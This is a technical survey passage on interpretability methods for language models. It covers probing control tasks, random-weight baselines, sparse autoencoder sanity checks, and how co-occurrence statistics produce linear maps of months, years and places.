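Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 by running the same control task on the trained network and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both. For a linear probe, it fell from 48.8 per cent on the trained network to 35.8 on the random copy, and for a probe with hidden layers, from 69.6 to 45.7.

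They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. Its control accuracy was 74.5 on the trained network and 7.7 on the random one. This method was the worst of the three by selectivity on the trained network, with 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, but the best when checked on a random network, where it was the least able to learn real tags.

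The result refutes the simple reading of control accuracy, but not Hewitt and Liang's use of it on ELMo's two layers. To solve a control task, a probe has to identify the word from the activations, which can make that easy or hard. Their explanation of the difference between the layers relies on this. Control accuracy is best understood as a property of a probe and a set of activations together, so a probe's selectivity has to be measured again for each network.

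### Information and description length

A more basic objection is that restraining the probe is a mistake. As Belinkov recounts, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) treat a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, $I(z;h)$, which is how many bits the activations $h$ reveal about the property $z$. A weak probe underestimates this number, so one should use the most powerful probe available. In place of random labels, they apply a control function $c$ to the activations, for example one that keeps only the identity of the word, and calculate how much information is lost:

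$$G = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h))$$

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) replied that this criterion and selectivity are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. Another problem is that an ideal probe would find the same amount of information in a trained transformer as in an untrained one, because the final vector almost surely identifies the prompt even before training. This definition of information is sound, but it ignores how easily the information can be extracted, which is the difference most researchers use probes to find. In another 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should report both accuracy and complexity for a range of probes.

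Voita and Titov (2020) combined the two in a single number, the description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of $t_1$ tags without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible tags. Both sides train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything so far, and so on through $S$ batches. The total cost is

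$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. With 45 tags, a tag costs about 5.5 bits without a probe and 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9. A probe that picks up a simple rule soon pays very little per tag. A probe that memorizes has to pay again for every word it hasn't met before, even if it reaches the same accuracy in the end.

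According to Belinkov, description length did show such differences between real tasks and control tasks. Lovering and colleagues (2021) also found that a model's predictions tend to agree with the properties that are easy to extract by this measure. But a variable that the loss forces into a simple form also has a short description, so the measure is no better than selectivity at distinguishing a forced variable from a surprising one.

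### Changing what the instructions mean

Random tags work as a control for a property that belongs mostly to single words, such as part of speech. The state of an Othello board or an account balance depends on a whole sequence, and most long sequences occur only once, so there is no recurring item to label at random. The concern with a probe for these variables is that it may have computed the variable itself from a record of the inputs in the activations; it is unlikely to have memorized its answers.

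Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this case. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after it ran, but never the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time.

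While the model wrote a program, probes predicted three facts about the robot from the model's activations: the direction it faced, its distance from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2 per cent, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3 per cent.

Perhaps the model only kept a list of the instructions, and the probes learned to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions mean. They reran the same programs under the new meanings, which put the robot in different places, and trained new probes to predict these new states from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a probe should learn either set of meanings about as easily.

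One alternative, "flip", swaps left and right turns. The other, "adversarial", reassigns everything: for example, "move" now means "turn left" and "turn right" means "move". (Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but they changed only the labels and left the running network alone.)

| Probe | Real meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
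| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Probes for the real meaning did better every time. The control also exposed a false success early in training, when the model wrote the same few programs whatever the grids showed, at one point always nine "pick up marker" instructions. The probes appeared to do well at that stage because they had so few cases to learn, but probes for the flipped meaning did just as well.

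How strongly the differences support the claim that the model tracks the robot depends on whether the alternatives are fair. Flip is as hard as the real meaning, but a probe can often get the flipped state by mirroring the real one, so the gap should be small even if the model does track the robot. The adversarial meaning could produce a gap even if the model doesn't, because four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two under the real meaning, which makes its direction harder to follow whatever the activations contain. In a further experiment with blank grids in place of the "after" grids, the linear probe's advantage for the real over the adversarial meaning was as large as 25 points for direction and never above 6 for position, which fits this explanation. However, the gaps for both alternatives were near zero in the middle of training, when the model already wrote varied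 programs, and grew as its programs became correct. A fixed difference in difficulty would not produce that pattern by itself, although all the probes did poorly in the middle of training, which left less room for a gap.

Another possibility is that the model recalled states it had seen. The training programs all had at least six instructions, so the grid after one to five instructions was never the final grid of a training program. The probe with two hidden layers still read the robot's direction correctly in 87 to 89 per cent of these cases. However, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 51.5 per cent after the fifth instruction to 59.9 per cent after the sixth, and Jin and Rinard accept that the model does some recall alongside the tracking.

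The experiment is good evidence against the view that the activations contain only a list of instructions and the probe computes everything else. It does not show how much of the 82.3 per cent is due to the probe, which reached 76.1 per cent on a meaning the model had no reason to learn. It also does not test whether the model uses the robot's state.

It also doesn't address whether the loss forced the model to track the robot. Knowing where the robot is now helps a great deal in choosing an instruction that leads to the final grid. The network therefore needs the robot's state for its current output, so one would expect the close match between probe accuracy and the proportion of correct programs during training ($R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.90). The model could instead work out the whole program from the grids at the start and then write it down. Jin and Rinard looked for signs of such planning by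 probing for future states. Two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3 per cent, against 75.6 for repeating the true current state. One instruction ahead, no probe beat that baseline. The result is therefore most informative for readers who held the hypothesis the paper tested, that a model trained only on text doesn't represent what programs do.

### Control tasks in 2026

Control tasks are still standard practice. Barez and colleagues list them first among their methodological standards for probing. They describe the method as assigning random labels to inputs, but don't mention that a word must get the same label every time it appears for the method to work.

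*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used a control task with a random label for each token. Nothing a probe memorized could help it on new tokens, so control accuracy stayed near chance by construction. Between two points in one network, selectivity rose by 26.70 points and plain accuracy by 26.71. As the paper acknowledges, this kind of control marks the level of chance and doesn't measure what the probe can memorize. The same applies to the study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave each question its own random letter and tested the probe on questions it had not seen.

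*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects control tasks for probes that read the number of characters, arguing in part that its probe, a single linear layer, has very little capacity to memorize. That argument is weak on its own, because a linear probe on ELMo got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right.

Other researchers have adapted control tasks to the specific shortcut they are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among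 the states at each position. All 50 probes scored higher than their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) wanted to find out whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates suspect questions from fresh ones may only be detecting that they differ in topic or style, and random labels would not reveal this. Braun therefore added a second baseline, a classifier that uses only surface features such as word choice, length and punctuation. Subtracting its accuracy from the probe's can produce false alarms. In simulations without any contamination, the false alarm rate rose from 3 to 99 per cent as the number of surface features grew, because the extra features made the classifier less accurate and the probe look better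 by comparison. In tests on real models, one p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the baseline itself.

The most ambitious extension brings in the loss. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 properties, among them part of speech, through the training of two language models from the Pythia family. At each of 19 stages they trained a probe and took the directions it used. They then calculated the gradient of the next-token loss, which shows how small changes in the activations would affect the loss, and measured what share $\pi$ of its squared length lay along those directions. A random set of $k$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions would get a share of $k/d$ on average, so they defined

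$$\mathrm{OE}=\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d},\qquad \mathrm{CE}=\mathrm{OE}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

where the control value comes from a probe trained on random tags. A positive CE, or "Concept Energy", means that the loss is more sensitive to the directions for the real property than to those for the random one.

In the larger model, 59 per cent of the Concept Energy measurements were positive in the first 32 training steps and 90 per cent from step 64 onward. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For part of speech, it peaked early and then declined, but stayed above zero. These measurements give evidence that selectivity alone can't provide, that the loss depends on the directions a probe finds. But each measurement describes one network at one stage of its training, and a different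 network might reach the same loss without those directions.

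## Untrained networks and sparse autoencoders

Besides changing the labels, as in a control task, researchers can run the same probe with the original labels on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes on these copies often do surprisingly well, because random layers preserve much of their input and because their activations have many dimensions.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer almost surely gives every prompt its own final vector. Random layers also tend to keep similar inputs close together. For instance, multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves the relative distances between vectors. A probe trained on some sentences can therefore work on similar ones, even though the network has learned nothing.

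High dimension helps a linear probe fit its training data because the probe has one adjustable weight per dimension. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover showed that for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with no accidental alignments among them, a linear classifier can reproduce every possible assignment of two labels as long as $n \le d+1$, and half of all assignments when $n = 2(d+1)$. With 4,096 dimensions, it can fit any two-way labelling of 4,097 sentences, but a good fit to those sentences doesn't guarantee success on new ones.

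*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) tested how well random layers encode sentences. It used them to combine pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors into one vector per sentence, and trained only a linear classifier on top. In classifying questions by type, pooling the word vectors directly gave 81.5 per cent accuracy, while randomly projecting them to 4,096 dimensions first gave 88.8. InferSent, whose layers were trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs, scored 90.8. Across ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random method by only 1.7 points on average.

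Probing researchers had run into the same problem a year earlier. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes for parts of speech on recurrent networks. With all the labelled sentences, the probe scored 93.8 per cent on the first layer of an untrained network and 96.7 on that of a trained language model, a gap of about 3 points. With 1 per cent of the sentences, the scores were 74.5 and 94.8, a gap of about 20 points, and giving each word its most frequent tag would have scored 81.8. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough examples recognises a word and its neighbours and memorises the tags that go with them. In support of this, they found that probes could identify nearby words more accurately from the untrained networks than from any trained one.

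Interventions need the same check. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps in a variable's value from another input, translates back and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In their experiments, nonlinear translations perfectly matched randomly initialized language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models couldn't do. As training went on, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect match.

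### Sparse autoencoders and automatic scores

A probe needs a variable to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find variables that they haven't named in advance. The idea rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space, with only a few active at once. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

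$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Some SAEs enforce this sparsity with a penalty on the size of $z$, and others keep only the $k$ largest entries (TopK).

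An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect. In automatic interpretability scoring, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short explanation of the latent. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other passages. In the version called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the latent is active on those tokens. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for this, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

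### Random networks with high scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and let 32 of them be active at once. They compared five versions of each model:

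- the trained model;
- the model at "step 0", with the random weights it had before training;
- a model with every weight redrawn from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained input vectors for tokens and the trained output matrix left in place;
- a control, namely the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's input vector, so that a word never had the same vector twice.

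They sampled 100 latents per SAE and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write the explanations and take the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomized versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap with the trained version narrowed as models grew. The randomized versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

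One standard measure, the one most closely connected to the training objective, was no use for this comparison. It replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and records how much worse the network's predictions become, but a random network predicts badly either way.

Sparse structure can survive random layers. Suppose the vectors entering a layer have the form $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse and the columns of $D$ are feature directions. A random matrix $W$ turns this into $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse $z$ but new feature directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers may even make their input look sparser. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more in the Pythia models. They also warn against generalising from text to board games, where an earlier study found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure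 from trained networks than from random ones.

The trained and random models did differ in the kinds of latents that earned the scores. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random models, where latents active on many tokens usually had poor explanations. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score.

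In the step-0 version of the largest model, for example, one latent was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a version with redrawn weights, another was active on the letters "lat" in both "latimes" and the surname "Dovlatov".

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, had made a similar point about the paper's first version. Single-token latents are the easiest to explain, because "active on this word" predicts nearly everything about them. Average scores can therefore be high for any network that gives the same word a consistent vector. The commenters also recalled Anthropic's random-weights check from 2023, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the result. They found many single-token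 latents, for words such as "file" and "nature", and could make little sense of the rest.

These replies explain why the scores are high, but they don't make the scores evidence of learned computation. Entropy is a rough first attempt to measure how abstract a latent is, which the scores miss. The noise control had consistently high entropy but the worst explanations, so entropy is informative only in combination with the score. Entropy also fails to identify latents that respond to one token only in certain contexts. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in a single SAE that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. Such a latent has an entropy near zero, even though computing it requires the context as well as the word. A better test would check whether a latent distinguishes between uses of the same word, which the latent for "trainers" did not.

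### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE rather than the network. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds in two trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction and only the encoder learns. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions may move, but their cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at least 0.8. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

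The tests included sparse probing, which finds the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a probe on that latent alone. In the causal editing test, researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents active at a time:

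| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. About 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder.

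Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because their headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each test. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder equalled the full SAE on editing but was 6 points behind on probing. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per condition, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't establish that the baselines are equally good.

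The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each latent can still learn a lot. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible cosine with a right-angled direction from 0.6 to 0.31. Probing then falls from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. These scores are still high, and they are better evidence for the paper's argument than those from the original setting.

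The paper's artificial test is harder to dispute because the correct directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all from among the most common. TopK, the design that Heap and colleagues mostly used, recovered 43 per cent, but its frozen versions were again competitive on real activations. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a related failure in SAEs trained with little computing power. Their reconstructions seemed to have stopped improving, yet the similarity between directions from different runs was within 1.5 per cent of that expected for random directions.

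Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs. Their main experiments used only trained networks, so the results concern whether the SAE learned the right directions. They don't address whether training gave the network anything for an SAE to find, which Heap and colleagues' comparison does.

### What subtracting the baseline removes

Researchers apply the same kind of probe to a trained network and a copy with random weights, using the same inputs and labelled data. Subtracting the copy's score from the trained network's score removes what the inputs, architecture, probe and labels can achieve without training the network. The difference still includes everything that training produced, whether or not the loss required it.

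In the bank-account example, a linear probe might find the balance far more accurately after training than before. This would show that training made the balance easier to decode linearly, but a network that needs the balance to answer correctly would show the same improvement. In terms of Bayes' rule, a random network can't represent the rival hypothesis $R$, because $R$ has to explain the low loss and a random network doesn't have low loss. To test whether low loss requires representing a variable, one needs other networks that do the task equally well.

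The subtraction is not exact either, because a probe may use different information in the two networks. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the probe on the untrained network probably got its 93.8 per cent by memorizing combinations of words. The probe on the trained network scored 3 points more, but it may have relied on grammar for far more than those 3 points. The gap was much larger when the probes had little training data, which suggests that the probe on the trained network did rely on grammar this heavily.

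### Which baseline to use

Random baselines differ in how much of the trained network they keep.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score after training can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialization | Input and architecture | Any effect of training, including a change in the size of the weights |
| Redrawn weights with matched mean and variance | Also the overall scale of each weight matrix | Mostly how training arranged the weights |
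| Shuffled weights | Also the exact set of values in each matrix | How training arranged the weights |
| Random layers with trained token vectors | Also what the token vectors learned | What the layers learned |
| Training on shuffled data | Architecture, training procedure and some statistics of the data | The structure that shuffling destroyed |

Heap and colleagues found that versions with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 version did, especially in the larger models. They suspect this is because redrawing preserved the scale of the weights. If so, researchers who compare the trained model only with the step-0 version could mistake a difference caused by weight scale for one caused by learning.

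One random copy is also too few for a statistical test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the analysis on $B$ randomized networks and calculating

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

With one copy, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 copies. The same paper lists partly trained networks as possible baselines. Comparing against them would show what the later part of training added.

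Training on shuffled data takes the most compute of these options, and what it tests depends on the shuffle. Shuffling the words within each sentence removes their order but preserves information about which words occur together. Shuffling words across the whole collection preserves only their frequencies. If a variable is decodable after training on ordinary text but not after training on text with the words shuffled within each sentence, it depends on word order in some way. But predicting the next word in ordinary text also depends on word order, so the network may still have needed to represent that variable to reduce the loss.

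## Months, years and places in language models

One of the best-known findings in probing is a map of the world inside a language model. Information about which words occur together may be enough to explain much of this finding.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found the map in Meta's Llama 2 models. They fed the models the names of places, people and works, along with news headlines, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. They put the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per name, and the true coordinates or dates in $Y$. Their probe was a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

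$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

The scores below are for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names outside the probe's training set. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Names | Number | Target | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
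| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

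The nonlinear probes did almost no better than the linear ones, so the information is available in linear form. Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date. When they fixed one of these neurons at different values, the 7-billion-parameter model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out.

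### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark saw a problem with their own result. If the activations contain only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country, a linear probe could multiply each direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. The resulting map would be good, but its geometry would come from the probe's training labels.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tried them on that country. They scored each place by the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true position than its own prediction did, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the average score was 0.071 when the country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this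 weak evidence for a real map, because directions for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama 2 probes. Within countries, the correlation between true positions and those decoded from the 7-billion-parameter model was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, $R^2$ fell below zero.

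The dispute at the time was mostly about the words "world model". In *muddles about models*, a newsletter post from October 2023, Marcus quoted the paper as claiming that language models learn "literal world models". The published version claims only "basic ingredients of a world model" and accepts that a map of fixed places is not a model of how the world changes. Marcus objected that a correlation with location is no substitute for a map, and that researchers had been extracting rough geography from word statistics since at least 2009. The computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that the probe had put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis argued that if the model used this map, it should get the distances to those cities wrong in the same way, and bet heavily that it wouldn't.

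In their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark replied to the point about earlier work by saying that those studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not run simple word statistics on their own, much larger sets of names. The experiment with the fixed neuron shows that something related to dates affects the model's output, which is less than Davis asked for.

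### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical account of where such maps come from. They start with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, within 16 words in their experiments. They define the co-occurrence matrix

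$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\;\approx\;\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

An entry of $M$ is positive if its two words occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if less often. Training word2vec, a standard embedding method, comes close to choosing vectors whose inner products match $M$. An eigenvector $\phi$ of $M$ is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplying by $M$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue. If the word vectors have too few dimensions to match $M$ perfectly, the best choice is to keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector kept gives word $i$ the coordinate $\sqrt{|\lambda|}\,\phi(i)$.

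The theory's main assumption is that, for words such as months, years or places, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between $i$ and $j$ in time or space. March and April would then have the same entry as August and September. The assumption holds well for months and years in Wikipedia, where the entries decrease roughly exponentially with distance.

The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. Take the months, and write $C(a)$ for the entry of two months that are $a$ steps apart. Multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers replaces each month's number with a weighted sum over all months, and the weights depend only on how far away those months are. Now let the list be a cosine wave, $\cos(kx)$ for month $x$, that fits a whole number of times into the year. The months $a$ steps before and after $x$ have equal weights, and together they contribute

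$$C(a)\left[\cos k(x+a)+\cos k(x-a)\right]=2\,C(a)\cos(ka)\,\cos(kx)$$

Every pair of months therefore gives the original wave times a constant, and so does the whole sum. The same steps work for a sine wave and give the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. A cosine and a sine of equal size trace a circle.

### Four seasons

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for the seasons. Suppose a season has a co-occurrence value of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite one (the numbers are made up). In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

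$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.1&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

It has four eigenvectors:

- $(1,1,1,1)$, with eigenvalue $1+0.4+0.1+0.4=1.9$;
- $(1,0,-1,0)$, with eigenvalue $1-0.1=0.9$;
- $(0,1,0,-1)$, also with eigenvalue $0.9$;
- $(1,-1,1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $1-0.4+0.1-0.4=0.3$.

The first eigenvector gives all seasons the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector, as is usual for plots of this kind, removes it. The two with eigenvalue 0.9 are a cosine and a sine with a period of one year. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.9}$ puts spring at $(0.67, 0)$, summer at $(0, 0.67)$, autumn at $(-0.67, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -0.67)$. The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the matrix contained only how often pairs of words occur together.

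The last eigenvector moves spring and autumn up by 0.27 and summer and winter down by the same amount, which bends the circle into the rim of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find the same saddle in three-dimensional plots of the months. But the flat circle accounts for 1.8 of the remaining 2.1 units of variance. In general, the more smoothly co-occurrence falls with distance, the more of the variance the slow waves account for.

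Years don't form a loop, so the waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles across them. The slowest wave rises once from the earliest year to the latest, and the years form an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. For places, the waves run across a two-dimensional map.

### How a linear probe reads a coordinate from waves

If a word's coordinates are waves, a linear probe can add them up to approximate the position itself. With positions scaled to run from $-1$ to $1$,

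$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x-\tfrac12\sin 2\pi x+\tfrac13\sin 3\pi x-\dots\right)$$

A probe with access to only the $r$ largest components misses the fast waves at the end of this sum. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be its squared error as a share of the total variation in position, so that $R^2=1-\varepsilon^2$. Karkada and colleagues prove that, as the number of words grows, some linear probe achieves

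$$\varepsilon^2(r)\;\le\;\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left[\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D}-\frac{\sqrt D}{2}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for a map, and $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions (2 for a line, $\pi$ for a disc). With 11 components, the error for a date is at most 0.12, so $R^2$ is at least 0.88. The same guarantee for a map takes about 100 components, because the error falls only as $1/\sqrt r$ in two dimensions. Llama 2's activations have thousands of dimensions.

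The proof assumes that the words are evenly spaced on a loop and that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. It concerns the best possible fit to all the words, so it doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on some of them will work on the others. Karkada and colleagues tested this on embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 random years. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years spiked when the number of components reached 60, the number of training examples, but a ridge penalty removed the spike.

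### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and extracted activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve of the predicted shape. In the embeddings, the curve for the years had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't fit the pattern of the others.

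The match is good but not exact. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, because it assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. The test on the 48 contiguous US states is only qualitative. Karkada and colleagues chose two parameters by eye, and for Gemma they left out the largest component because it mostly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York. The remaining patterns varied slowly across the map, as predicted.

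Their most surprising experiment removed the data that the explanation seems to need. They set every entry of the matrix for two months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance would have it, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when choosing the plane to plot, because the word has another meaning.)

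The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. We can see how such words restore the circle by setting all sixteen entries in the matrix above to zero and adding four words, one per season, such as "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski". Their co-occurrence with the seasons and with one another follows the old pattern of 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4. The largest eigenvalues of the new eight-by-eight matrix are 3.07, 1.46 and 1.46. The pair at 1.46 again puts the four seasons on a circle in calendar order, with a radius of 0.45 instead of 0.67.

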